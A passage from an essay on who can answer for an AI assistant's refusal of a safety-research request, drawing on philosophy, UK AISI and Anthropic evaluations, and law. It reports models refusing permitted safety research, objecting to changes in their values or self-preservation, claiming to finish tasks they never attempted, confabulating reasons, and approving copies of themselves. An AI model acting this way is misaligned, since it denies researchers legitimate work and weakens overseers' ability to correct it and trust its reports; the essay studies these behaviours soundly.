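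On some views, the fresh instance has a closer tie to the refusal. Beckmann and Butlin take seriously the idea that a mind might consist of a model together with a stable persona, such as the helpful assistant that training produces. If that mind extends across conversations, the fresh instance belongs to the same mind as the refuser and resembles Wilson, who had no memory of the robbery. It would still have to learn its reasons from the record. Chalmers's comparison with the television series *Severance* suggests the opposite. The show's office workers have one set of memories at work and another at home. A man at home shares a body with his working self, but he cannot say why that self refused an order, and many viewers would hesitate to blame him for it.

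If models are not moral agents, it makes no difference whether a later instance adopts the argument for the refusal, because a product has displayed an argument that nobody has yet endorsed. The software company would have a position to defend only if it gave the researcher that argument as its own.

### Telling a fresh instance only that "you refused"

An instance that has only what the researcher has typed cannot know why the refusal happened. It can work out what might justify refusing such a request, but its guess would be the same if the refusal had never taken place. It should reply that it has no record of the conversation and would need to see the transcript. When users asked ChatGPT about David Mayer's name, the instance that confidently described a safeguard had no more access to the filter than the one that admitted it did not know.

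Addressing the fresh instance as "you" also encourages it to treat the refusal as its own, though it may not be. How readily a model replies "I refused because..." depends on its training. *The Artificial Self*, a 2026 paper by Raymond Douglas and colleagues, explores the conceptions models could have of their own identity and what might follow from each. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained such conceptions into models to see what would change.

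Hao and Ho took five openly available models and trained five copies of each, giving each copy a different answer to the question of what "I" refers to. The answers were the model's weights, the running process with its current text, the model's family of related versions, its goal, and its preferences. Each copy learned its answer from 1,200 short dialogues that stated what the model was and when it would cease to exist, but expressed no wishes or values. They then told the models that an identical deployment was running elsewhere, with the same weights, text, goal and preferences, and asked whether that deployment was them.

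Before this training, fewer than 1% of the responses said yes. Afterward, the share was 70% with training to identify with the weights, 80% with goals, 83% with preferences, 39% with the family, and zero with the running process. Many of the negative answers for the family, though, described the two deployments as parts of one self.

The models were partly applying definitions they had just learned, for example that anything with the same weights is "you" and that a replay of the same text in another process is not. That matters to the researcher because the facts about the other deployment were the same in every case, yet a modest amount of training moved the answer from almost never to usually. If a fresh instance says "I refused because...", the "I" is evidence of how its developer trained it and very weak evidence that it is the one who refused. "That was a different instance, so I can't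 answer for it" is no better evidence that it isn't. Hao and Ho note that OpenAI's Model Spec does not specify what the assistant's "I" refers to and that Anthropic's constitution treats Claude's nature as an open question, so the pronoun may not reflect a deliberate decision by the developer.

Such training doesn't make the model's "because" any better supported either. A model that has learned to identify with its weights still has no access to earlier conversations, so it would claim the refusal more readily without knowing any more about it. The fresh instance has a weaker case than the deployment that Hao and Ho described, which shared the original's text as well as its parameters. The researcher can read "I refused because silence about fraud is harmful" as "silence about fraud would be a reason to refuse", which may be true and worth discussing but is not a claim about the past.

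A defender of the "I" could reply that owning an act is part of what makes someone responsible for it. Keshet requires that an agent can recognise an action as its own. If a model consistently treated the acts of earlier instances as its own, kept their promises and corrected their mistakes, its "I" would deserve more respect. Some evidence suggests that a model's self-conception affects its choices as well as its pronouns. The models trained to identify with their weights agreed to a shutdown in 74% of responses if an identical deployment would take over their work, but in only 18% if the replacement was unrelated. Before training, the figures were 47% and 58%. Still, these were choices in imaginary scenarios, and sincerely believing that you committed a stranger's crime doesn't make you answerable for it.

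Training models to own their earlier refusals could also have side effects. The models that identified with their weights approved an unnecessary proposal to copy their own deployment in 53% of responses, compared with 15% before training. A developer would have to weigh that against the convenience of an assistant that discusses last month's conversations in the first person. Hao and Ho used small training sets and trained each model only once, so the effect might not survive further training.

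### Questions that expose a bad answer

A later instance can mislead the researcher without intending to. It may apologise because the researcher sounds annoyed, but the apology is only polite if the instance has no tie to the refusal or doesn't know what was wrong with it. It may invent reasons, as Lindsey's model did for "bread". Or it may defend the refusal until the researcher objects and then abandon it, whether or not the objection is sound.

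Asking the instance whether it tends to give in does not help. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, models almost always denied that they would abandon a correct answer under pressure. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never do so, although its measured rate varied by subject.

A better approach is to create situations in which a good answer and a bad one would differ. For each question, the researcher should use a new copy of the saved conversation or a fresh instance, because an instance that can see its earlier answers may simply stay consistent with them.

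| What to do | Sign of a bad answer | Sign of a better one |
|---|---|---|
| Ask which reasons the record contains, and for the words that express each | Reasons with no words behind them | Quotations, with any guesses labelled as guesses |
| Tell a fresh instance that it refused a request nobody ever made | An apology or an explanation | "I have no record of that" |
| In a copy of the conversation, change the stated objection to one about copyright | It defends copyright just as firmly | It says the objection looks out of place |
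| Say only that the refusal was annoying, and in another copy only that it was admirable | It withdraws the refusal in one and finds new merits in the other | It holds the same position in both |
| Raise the taxi receipts | Immediate surrender, or the same defence again | It says what the objection changes and what it leaves standing |
| Give the full record to another company's model | Both give the same explanation, so the later instance has shown no special knowledge | It gives a further reason that the researcher can test |

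The request that nobody made is the most revealing of these, because the instance must invent any reason it gives for refusing it. If the researcher tries this with ten fresh instances and all ten give a reason, the rate of invention is probably at least 72% by the Wilson method, and an explanation of the real refusal from the same kind of instance deserves almost no weight. If all ten ask for the record instead, there is one less reason to distrust their later explanations, though those explanations could still be false.

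Changing the stated objection requires the software company's help, since ordinary users usually cannot edit the assistant's replies. A model that defends the false copyright objection may not have noticed the change, which Claude Opus 4.5 often missed in tests by Wang and colleagues. Its defence of the real objection would then probably also come from reading the transcript, and the researcher should treat it as an interpretation. If the model rejects the false objection and accepts the real one, it may still remember nothing and just find the real one more in character. Lindsey's experiments suggest that it might be doing more than that, but the researcher cannot inspect its internal states.

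Pressure can also change who is answering. Beckmann and Butlin note that users can push a model into behaving as if it had acquired a new character. If a mind consists of an instance together with its persona, a researcher who argues until the assistant drops its usual character may get a confession from a different mind from the one first questioned. Raising relevant objections over a few exchanges is more informative than insisting for an hour.

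Several of these questions involve telling the instance something false. This is ordinary product testing if models are not moral agents, but if they are, it is uncomfortable to deceive someone while asking them to account for themselves. Duff's view that answering is a right of the accused would then count against deceiving the instance in the conversation whose answer the researcher plans to rely on. The researcher can make the false statements to separate copies, although each copy has as good a claim to honest treatment as the original. The request for quotations and the objection about taxi receipts require no deception, so the researcher can begin with those.

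If a later instance gives a new reason that holds up under this questioning, the researcher can test that reason by changing the request and sending it to fresh instances. Suppose the instance in the reopened conversation says it refused mainly because the small model would also screen payments to suppliers. If fresh instances refuse just as often when the researcher states in the request that the model will never see such payments, the explanation is probably wrong, even if the later instance defends it sincerely.

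## Ask what the model version can answer for

The model version existed when the refusal happened and still exists after the conversation ends, while a later instance may have no connection to the refusal. The version also has the disposition that led to it. If 18 of 20 fresh instances refuse the same request, they must share whatever makes them refuse, and they share only the request, the software company's hidden instructions and the parameters. When the head of the laboratory calls the assistant preachy, the complaint makes most sense if it is about the version, since a single instance does too little to get that reputation.

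The main objection is that a version can't answer questions by itself, since its parameters produce no text until somebody runs them. A researcher who tries to question the version is therefore questioning a new instance, which wasn't involved in the refusal.

This objection isn't decisive, because a company also has to speak through others. When an airline apologises for a cancelled flight, an employee writes the letter. Passengers can still take it as the airline's apology because the airline authorised the employee to write it and must honour any refund promised in it. But nobody has authorised an instance to speak for its version, and a promise by one instance does not bind the next. The comparison only helps if the version resembles something that can answer through others.

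### A trait, an office or a group

A character trait is the best of the obvious comparisons for a model version. Stubbornness might explain both a man's long marriage and the loss of his job, but anyone who wants his reasons has to ask him. Similarly, a version's parameters explain what many instances do but can't justify any of it. The comparison is imperfect because a trait belongs to one person, while thousands of instances may have the same parameters at once. Parameters also hold much more than one trait, and unusual instructions can bring out quite different characters. But if a version is even roughly like a trait, evidence about the version can show whether the refusal was in character, which is what attributability requires.

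An office would be more useful to the researcher. The new head of an ethics committee can answer for her predecessor's decision because she has the file and the power to reverse the decision. If each instance held the same office in turn, a new one could answer for the refusal in the same way. But an institution has to create an office and arrange for the papers to pass from one holder to the next, and an instance inherits only the model's parameters. The software company could create such an office by logging refusals and letting a designated instance uphold or withdraw them, although it could also give the job to a person or to another developer's model. The office would belong to the company, whichever model filled it. And if the file records only "refused on principle", the new holder knows no more about the reasons than the applicant does.

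A model version doesn't seem to be a group with its instances as members. A jury can reach a verdict as a group because the jurors talk to one another and have a rule for deciding, but the instances of a version mostly never communicate. If the researcher polled a hundred of them and reported the majority view, this would be a survey, and the minority would carry on as before. Some products run several instances as a team with shared notes. Such a team might count as a group, but it would contain only those instances. Instances don't seem to think of the version as "we", either. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic interviewed three instances of it, and each identified more with itself than with the other instances of Opus 4.6 or with Claude in general. These statements are weak evidence because they depend heavily on training.

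### How two versions of Claude refused safety research

If a version is like a character, we should be able to describe it and compare it with others. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has done this for refusals much like the researcher's. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) covers Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 and a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 called Opus 4.5 Preview. The institute was looking for sabotage, but two of the models often declined the work openly.

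In each test, the model acted as a research assistant inside a simulated leading AI company. A second model, also Sonnet 4.5, followed a written scenario, played the human user and made up the output of the tools that the tested model called. The software imitated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. If the tested model refused, the second model could return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach, so the tested model could both refuse and comply in the same scenario.

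Souly and colleagues built the scenarios by varying the purpose of the research, the method, the model to be studied and whether the assistant worked with a user or alone. Some purposes were ordinary, such as improving a model's mathematics or fixing its tool-use errors. Others concerned safety, such as reducing false whistle-blowing, weakening self-preservation or changing a model's values. The methods included writing training data, summarising experiments and choosing a system to monitor a model's traffic. One combination, writing training data to reduce false whistle-blowing, is nearly what the researcher requested. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes the safety tasks as adjusting "hypothetical future models", and the researcher's instance also objected on behalf of a future model.

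Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 Preview refused many of the safety tasks. Opus 4.1 refused far fewer, and GPT-5 showed no similar pattern. Souly and colleagues then compared conditions to see what affected the refusals:

| Change to the scenario | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|
| An ordinary purpose replaces the safety purpose | Far fewer from Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 Preview |
| The research concerns another model, not the assistant itself | No overall difference |
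| In ordinary research, the second model no longer has orders to look for misconduct | Fewer from Sonnet 4.5, slightly more from Opus 4.5 Preview |
| The assistant reasons in writing first | Somewhat fewer from Opus 4.5 Preview, little change for Sonnet 4.5 |
| The assistant works alone | No clear pattern |

The purpose of the research mattered most, as one would expect if the models were judging that purpose. But the test itself caused some refusals of ordinary research. The second model, which was told to find misconduct, sometimes made a harmless task sound worse. It turned a request to improve mathematics into a request for a model that solves pupils' homework instead of teaching them, and the tested models sometimes refused the new version.

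The models gave several reasons for refusing. Some objected to the direction of the research, saying that self-preservation can be worth keeping or that a model should be able to report wrongdoing when it sees fit. When the research was on the assistant itself, some replied that an AI should not take part in its own training and that people should approve and oversee such work. Others called the task too broad or declined to make changes that directly affected models in use, and sometimes offered recommendations instead.

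The objection to self-training doesn't explain the results well, because refusals were about as common when the research concerned a different model. The assistant may have suspected that this other model would replace it, a possibility Souly and colleagues mention, or it may have found a different objection when that one didn't apply. In either case, a reason a version often gives may not be what makes it refuse.

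The refusals were also not always firm. When working alone, the assistant had a tool for reporting that it had finished, and both models often used it without attempting the task. If a model stopped without using the tool, it received automatic messages to continue. After two or three of these, the models sometimes reconsidered whether the task was harmful and then did it. Opus 4.5 Preview also sometimes began its written reasoning by considering a refusal, then decided it was overthinking the implications and went ahead.

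The institute's staff saw the same behaviour in their own work. Sonnet 4.5 refused to help format the descriptions of the test scenarios because it would not assist research involving deception or the measurement of harmful capabilities. Another time, a researcher wanted to edit transcripts so that models would report being in ordinary use during a test. Sonnet 4.5 refused until the researcher added a page of questions and answers on why the work mattered. Opus 4.5 Preview refused even with that page. These are only two incidents, but they show that the models also refused outside simulations.

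### How the refusals became rare

The institute next tested a snapshot of Opus 4.6 over three working days. According to the institute's summary, which Anthropic published, Opus 4.6 refused safety research in 26% of interactions, compared with 62% for Sonnet 4.5 and 60% for Opus 4.5. It was more willing to accept a user's explanation. It often completed the technical work while saying it disapproved of the research, so refusals had declined more than objections.

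In April 2026 the institute published *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, in which Kirk, Souly and colleagues tested four versions of Claude on a larger set of 297 scenarios. The model worked alone in every scenario. Claude Mythos Preview and a snapshot of Opus 4.7 hardly ever refused, though all four versions sometimes completed only part of a task.

Anthropic's own test gave a less clear result. It consists of single requests for help with programming in safety research, each with some background about the user and the project. The Claude 4.5 models refused around 60% of these, and Opus 4.6 refused 14%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports a refusal rate of 18% for that model with written reasoning, compared with 12% for Opus 4.6. Most of Mythos Preview's refusals were partial, and it offered to do whatever it considered safe. Whether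 the newer version "almost never refuses" therefore depends on the requests and on how one counts partial refusals. The institute also cautions that the models may have behaved differently because they could tell they were in a test.

Anthropic's statements only partly support the conclusion that it trained the refusals away. It says that it reproduced the refusals and "sought to address them" in Opus 4.6, which shows that it wanted them to decline but not that its efforts caused the whole decline. For Mythos Preview, it credits the general improvement on its alignment measures to changes in training and to the model's greater "capacity for discernment", without singling out refusals. In its summary of the April study, UK AISI calls the near absence of refusals an improvement but gives no cause.

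Anthropic also disputes that the earlier refusals reflected sound judgement. It found them fairly easy to avoid by rewording the request, and thinks the models reacted too strongly to wording common in misuse attempts, such as long, unrequested justifications. In one example, a user asked Opus 4.6 to help disguise test questions so that a model could not recognise them as a test. Opus 4.6 refused, arguing among other things that this would undermine safety evaluations, although the purpose was to make them more realistic. Anthropic found activity inside the model associated with harmful and deceptive requests before the reply began. It concluded that the model really perceived the task as harmful and was not using safety as an excuse.

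This is compatible with the institute's finding that purpose mattered. A model may respond to a request's apparent purpose but misread that purpose because of a suspicious phrase. A refusal based on that mistake is still a judgement. But Anthropic's detailed example comes from Opus 4.6, so it can't show that Opus 4.5 made the same mistake, let alone that the researcher's instance did.

### A successor that would not have refused

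Suppose the instance that refused was running on Opus 4.5, and the software company has since moved its customers to Opus 4.7. A fresh instance of Opus 4.7 could explain the refusal fairly well. It could read the transcript, point out that Opus 4.5 often objected to research of this kind, and give the best case for objecting. But if the researcher then repeated the request, it might well write the examples.

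An instance that would not have refused can explain the refusal but can't defend it as its own. It isn't in a position to disavow the refusal either. A new editor who would have printed an article that her predecessor rejected can invite the writer to resubmit it, but that is a separate decision, and her predecessor might still stand by the old one. An instance of Opus 4.6 might be in a more awkward position, since it could share the objection to the research but not think it justifies refusing.

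A person who changes their mind can answer for what they used to think, because they once held the old view and can usually say why they changed it. A newer version of Claude that disagrees with an earlier version's refusal hasn't changed its mind in this way, because it never held the old view. Even if its developer made it by training the older version further, no instance considered the reasons for the earlier refusal, rejected them and passed that conclusion on. Some training does teach models to treat their whole lineage as themselves, which might lead an instance to say "I used to be too cautious", but it would still be reporting a difference between versions.

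The head of the laboratory may conclude that the refusal was a mistake, since newer versions no longer make it. Their agreement would be some evidence if they had reached it independently. But Anthropic wanted fewer of these refusals and worked to reduce them, so Opus 4.6's compliance may mainly reflect Anthropic's view. The order of the releases also proves little. Opus 4.1 seldom refused and the later Opus 4.5 refused more often, so comparing only those two would have made refusing look like progress.

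The researcher also needs to know exactly which version refused, and a product name may not be enough. Anthropic says Opus 4.5 as released showed "somewhat fewer overrefusals" than the snapshot the institute tested, so a score for one version is only a rough guide to the other.

If models are not moral agents, nothing is lost when the successor cannot defend the refusal, because no version ever held a position. The version history is then a product history. The researcher can still use it to explain the delay to the head of the laboratory, and it gives the researcher a reason to try the newer version before spending another week on the old refusal.

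### Whether retraining holds a version to account

If a developer decides that a version refuses too much, it can train the tendency away. Although this addresses a fault, it doesn't hold the faulty version to account, because that version never improves. Its parameters are fixed, so retraining produces a different version, and the old one is either left as it was or deleted.

Correcting a disposition also differs from censuring someone. A piano tuner corrects a piano, and the only test is how it sounds afterwards. To censure someone is to tell them that they did wrong, which requires that they can understand it. This is why Duff objects to convicting defendants who cannot. Adjusting a model's parameters to make refusal less likely doesn't tell anyone that they did wrong. The instance that refused has ended, and the instances that produce replies during training need not learn that any refusal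 took place.

The institute's tests show some other ways to overcome a refusal. Sonnet 4.5 complied after it was given a page of questions and answers explaining why the research mattered. The automatic messages only told the model to continue. If models can respond to reasons at all, giving the model the page treated it as answerable in a way that sending the messages did not. Retraining by reward alone is closer to the messages, or even further from an argument, because it changes what future instances are inclined to do before anyone talks to them.

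A developer could make retraining more like censure by including a written account of what was wrong with the earlier refusals. Instances of the new version might fully understand the account, but they would be learning from another version's mistake, like medical students who study a surgeon's error. Teaching the students doesn't hold the surgeon to account. The difference between correction and reproach matters less with children, whose parents do both at once, because the child who hears the reproach is the one who misbehaved and will grow up with the lesson.

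People who demand accountability often want some assurance that the refusal won't happen again, and retraining can still give the laboratory that. But it provides no acknowledgement that the refusal was wrong and no compensation for the three weeks.

Retraining a model to correct a refusal can also be a mistake. If several hundred examples of silence would have taught the small model to ignore embezzlement, training away the refusal would remove a good disposition. If models are moral agents, doing so without considering their objection would also treat a conscience as a defect. In interviews before its release, instances of Opus 4.6 raised concerns about changes to its values during training. If models are not moral agents, retraining is a repair and nobody suffers an injustice. The repair may still be a bad one, and whoever ordered it should answer for that.

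### When the version has been retired

A developer eventually stops offering a version, and the researcher may then have no way to run it. It can be run again only if the parameters survive. If the developer has kept them, as Anthropic has promised to do for the models it retires, it could start the version again, reopen the saved conversation and repeat the request in fresh instances. The researcher would need the developer's cooperation to get this evidence, and a promise to preserve parameters doesn't commit the developer to running them for a university project.

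If the parameters are gone, nobody can restore the internal states behind the refusal. The transcript, any saved reasoning and published tests are still evidence. A researcher could use the institute's results to show that a refusal by Opus 4.5 was not unusual for research of this kind, but not to show why the model refused in that particular case.

Anyone who needs the repeated runs should ask the software company for them early, because the replies will remain readable after the version stops running.

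### Whether every instance should answer for one

If the version cannot answer by itself, perhaps each of its instances should answer for what any of them did. This idea has some merit because the instances share the same parameters. Where 18 of 20 refuse, an instance drafting somebody's email would very likely have refused the researcher too, so it can hardly claim that the refusal was out of character.

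But being likely to do something is different from having done it. If one identical twin breaks a window, the other is not answerable for it, even if we are sure the other would have done the same. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, reaches a similar view from Promise Theory, which describes how independent agents cooperate by announcing their intentions. Its basic principle is that no agent can promise on behalf of another, because each controls only its own behaviour. Burgess adds that a human clone would be an agent in its own right and "not the responsibility of the original".

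His principle fits instances imperfectly. Promise Theory assumes causally independent agents, whereas one set of parameters shapes every instance of a version. It is also about promises, and people sometimes answer for things they never controlled, as the new head of the ethics committee does. Still, the point about control is hard to dismiss here. An instance drafting an email could not have prevented the refusal, did not know of it and has not taken on a role that would make it responsible. Blaming it would also be odd in practice, since the person who wants the email would bear the consequences.

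The case is even weaker when the refusal was rare. If only one instance in 20 refuses, each of the other 19 could truthfully say that it would have written the examples, even though it runs on the same version.

The researcher can fairly ask any instance of the version the narrower question of whether it would refuse this request now, and why. If models are not moral agents, the replies are only measurements, and nobody needs to worry about blaming the wrong instance.

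## Ask the developer or the deployer

The researcher can also write to the software company and the AI company. Both employ people who can read the transcript, check the logs and remember next month what they said today. But neither company wrote the refusal, and the value of a company's answer depends on the capacity in which it responds.

| The company answers as | It can settle | It cannot settle |
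|---|---|---|
| Author of the values behind the refusal (usually the developer) | What the values mean, whether the company wanted them to cover such requests, and why it wants a model to have them | Why this instance gave them the weight it did |
| The party in whose name the assistant acted (usually the deployer) | Whether the refusal stands, what the hidden instructions said, and whether the university gets an apology or a refund | What the instance's own reasons were |
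| The only party left | Which records survive and who may see them | Anything that requires a tie to the refusal |

A developer that writes an AI's values is in much the same position as a legislature. Legislators can say what they meant by a statute and whether they regret it, but not why a particular judge read it as she did. If the developer's staff reply that they never wanted concern about wrongdoing to block work on false alarms, the researcher learns that the refusal misapplied the developer's values. The instance may still have had a reason the staff never considered.

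The company the assistant acted for has the most power to put things right, and that may be almost all the head of the laboratory cares about. But companies often give in to keep a customer, so a refund doesn't show that anyone there thinks the refusal was a mistake.

If both companies have closed, another firm may have bought their servers, along with a log of the conversation. That firm should hand over the log, as a landlord should hand over a former tenant's letters, but having the log doesn't enable the firm to explain the refusal.

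One company can have several of these roles. OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT and sells it under its own name, so its staff could explain a value, withdraw a refusal and report what a log contains, all in the same letter. The researcher should check which of these each paragraph of the letter does.

### The responsibility gap and its critics

Either company could object that nobody there chose this refusal or could have predicted it. Philosophers call this problem the "responsibility gap", a term Andreas Matthias used in 2004 for machines that learn and act on their own. People are normally responsible for what they control and can foresee, and the makers of such a machine may have too little control or foresight to be responsible for what it does. In 2007 Robert Sparrow argued similarly that if an autonomous weapon commits a war crime, it is unfair to blame the programmers, who could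 not predict its choice, or the officer who sent it, whose orders did not determine that choice. He also thought it pointless to blame the weapon, because nobody can punish it.

The argument is stronger for a particular refusal than for refusals of a certain type. Perhaps the developer never imagined a request about expense claims. But if it publicly permits its model to decline work on principle, it has foreseen that the model will sometimes do so, and it can measure how often before release.

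Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, denies that there is a gap. He borrows an example from Bernard Williams in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to call this bad luck and walk away. The child's parents can demand that he explain what happened and assure them that he took care, even if they already know he did. Kiener concludes that people are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and already had an obligation to guard against that type of harm. He calls this "strict moral answerability" because it does not depend on fault. Shoemaker disagrees that the driver is answerable, because the accident did not reflect the driver's judgement.

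In the researcher's case the harm is the delay, and both companies may have contributed to it. It is less obvious that they had an obligation to guard against it. Kiener's examples are crashes, discriminatory hiring and wrong diagnoses, next to which a late research project is a minor matter. Still, a company that sells an assistant for work should presumably take some care that it does not turn legitimate work away. (The researcher let three weeks pass before asking anyone about the refusal, and so has some explaining to do as well.)

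If Kiener is right, neither company can turn the researcher away by blaming the other. He imagines a self-driving car that speeds up because its software mistakes a brief gap in the fog for clear conditions, then skids because its owner has fitted fuel-efficient tyres with poor grip. Neither fault alone would have caused the crash, but Kiener holds the programmer and the owner each answerable for all of it. How much each contributed may affect how strongly each is obliged to answer and whom the victims should approach first. Likewise, if the refusal needed both a trained disposition and a line in the hidden instructions, on his view each company owes the researcher an answer about the whole refusal.

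Kiener admits that this leaves too many responsible people instead of too few. Nobody can question every engineer, tester and manager who worked on a product, yet picking out a few would be arbitrary. His solution is for someone to volunteer by declaring that they take responsibility. This gives others permission to hold them answerable, so singling them out is no longer unfair. The software company could do this by naming, in its terms of service, an office that answers for every refusal by its assistant.

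Such an office might not need to say much. The lorry driver's answer can be as short as "I did my best, but I failed", and the software company could similarly reply that it tested the assistant carefully and regrets the delay. This would answer for the company's own conduct, but the researcher still wouldn't know whether the instance had thought about embezzlement.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a research group leader whose AI agent manages her correspondence and gradually declines so many meetings that a student loses her supervision. The student is entitled to an answer from the leader even if nobody can reconstruct how the agent weighed her requests. The leader might justify the pattern, excuse it, show that it fell outside her duties, or deny that the agent caused the harm. If she can do none of these, she can acknowledge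 what happened and apologise. If she gave the agent good instructions and it failed to follow them, the company that provided it has to answer too.

Baum and colleagues restrict their analysis to individuals who supervise agents, and say that extending it to institutions would need further work. But a software company can write and revise instructions as well as a professor can, so their main point probably applies to companies too. The researcher is still owed an answer if the reasons have been lost, although the loss limits what the answer can contain.

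Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, assumes that only humans can be responsible. He argues that responsible people need to know what they are doing and owe reasons to those their actions affect. A banker who refuses someone credit because a system recommended it, and cannot explain the recommendation, has failed the applicant even if the recommendation was sound. On this view, the purpose of making AI systems explainable is to help people give those reasons to others.

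Coeckelbergh does not think this requires a complete explanation. People seldom give one another the full causal history of a decision; they select what the other person wants and needs to know, which they can often find out by asking. The head of the laboratory wants to know whether the next request will fail too, while the researcher wants to know whether the objection still holds given the point about taxi receipts. A well-prepared employee of the software company could discuss both in half an hour without understanding what any parameter does. The employee could also change position if the researcher made a good point, and so would pass the test of responding to a challenge.

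However, an employee can only pick out the relevant reason if somebody knows it. If nobody does, a helpful employee may offer a guess, and the researcher may be more inclined to believe it because a person made it.

### When a company repeats what its assistant said

The employee might say, "Our assistant judged that these examples would be harmful." *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) argues that a machine's statement gives nobody a reason to believe anything until a person takes responsibility for it. Asserting something is a way of acting, so if machines cannot be responsible for what they do, they cannot be responsible for what they assert.

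Sparrow and Flenady take their view of assertion from the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that to assert something is to commit yourself to defending it and to accepting what follows from it. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but makes no move to leave has not understood the words. Someone could also train a parrot to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. A listener may infer that something red is nearby, as they might from an instrument reading, but the parrot has not told them so. Sparrow and Flenady think AI outputs are like the parrot's squawks.

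A person can close the gap in a particular case by vouching for the machine. They then have to defend the claim by giving grounds for trusting the machine. Replying "the machine said so" gives no such grounds and is only an attempt to escape blame. The grounds need not include how the machine works inside. It may be enough that someone with a record of sound judgement has watched it for a long time and found it reliable.

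That is harder to arrange for a refusal on principle. Doctors can check a tumour-detection system against later biopsies, but no later test shows whether a piece of work was morally wrong. An employee who wants to vouch for the refusal therefore has to give the moral argument, for example that several hundred examples of silence would do more harm than false alarms, and defend it personally. Some employees won't be able to. Sparrow and Flenady warn that it may be unjust to hold people to claims they could not stand behind, and a junior help desk employee who has to sign the company's reply could easily be in that position.

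One may object that an argument can be good no matter who produces it. If the transcript had mentioned embezzlement, the researcher could have tested the idea on the small model without taking anyone's word for it. Sparrow and Flenady could reply that the researcher would then be the one vouching for it. This seems right, but it also shows that the gap matters less when a user can check an argument than when they have to take a verdict on trust.

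All of this assumes that models are not moral agents. If they are, the instance's two sentences may have been its own assertion, and the company would be supporting someone else's claim.

### An airline that disowned its chatbot

A company may deny responsibility for what its chatbot says, as Air Canada more or less did in a small claim in British Columbia. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. The same day, Moffatt visited the airline's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket being issued, but it linked to a page that contradicted this.

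Moffatt bought tickets there and back for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied for the reduction within days, but the airline would not pay. In February 2023 one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot.

Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers had no reason to trust one part of it more than another. Air Canada had a duty to Moffatt to take reasonable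 care that its information was accurate. It had not done so, and was therefore liable for negligent misrepresentation. It had to pay $650.88, the difference between the price of the tickets and the bereavement fares. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

If the software company told the researcher that the refusal was the assistant's own decision and not the company's concern, it would be making much the same argument. The ruling is a good reason to reject that argument, although it comes from a small-claims tribunal that other courts need not follow.

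The researcher would find it harder than Moffatt did to win money, because Moffatt's claim depended on an inaccurate statement and a loss from relying on it. The assistant truthfully said that it would not write the examples. The researcher would have a better case if the software company had advertised an assistant that writes any training data a customer needs. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms, but Rivers rejected that defence because the airline failed to produce them. A software company would presumably produce its contract, which may say that the assistant can decline requests.

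The case also shows that a tribunal can hold a company liable for its chatbot's wrong answer without explaining why the chatbot gave it. The airline did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was. Rivers awarded Moffatt most of the money claimed because the airline had not taken reasonable care, and did not need to know what had caused the error.

### Whether the law gives a refused user a right to reasons

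The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* sets out a right to an explanation under the European Union's AI Act. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision has legal effects on a person or affects them about as seriously, in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer about the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

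The right covers the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, in areas such as hiring, education, credit and border control, except those for critical infrastructure. EU or national law may make other exceptions.

The researcher's case meets almost none of the article's conditions. A general assistant asked for training data is not being used to hire people or grant credit. Nobody at the software company made a decision based on the assistant's output, because the refusal was the output. The delay is annoying, but it has no legal effect on the researcher and hardly affects their fundamental rights. Most chatbot refusals fall outside the article for the same reasons.

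The article more clearly protects a job applicant whom an employer rejects after an AI system ranks the candidates. It might cover a chatbot's refusal if a public office used the chatbot to assess benefit claims and rejected people on that basis. Even then, the claimants would be entitled to an explanation of the office's decision and the system's part in it, which need not include the factors behind the model's output.

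It is also unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. A consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the starting date. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act with the Digital Omnibus on AI. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that the amendment delayed the start of sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III.

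Article 86 is in the ninth chapter, so it seems to have kept its original date. *AI Act update*, from Luxembourg's industry federation FEDIL, also lists the Act's general provisions as applying from 2 August 2026. But the EU postponed the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. Until December 2027, a deployer could argue that no system yet counts as high-risk and that the right therefore doesn't apply to any system.

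Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, takes that other law to include the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has rules on automated decisions about individuals. Scholars dispute whether the GDPR contains a true right to an explanation. *The Right to Explanation* (2025) reads GDPR Articles 13 to 15 as mainly granting rights to information about automated decision-making. Either way, the GDPR would not help the researcher much, because the refusal was not a decision about the researcher as an individual. The law may change, since White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the EU is still negotiating amendments to the GDPR. For now, the university's contract with the software company is more likely to contain a duty to give reasons.

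### When the model refuses its own developer

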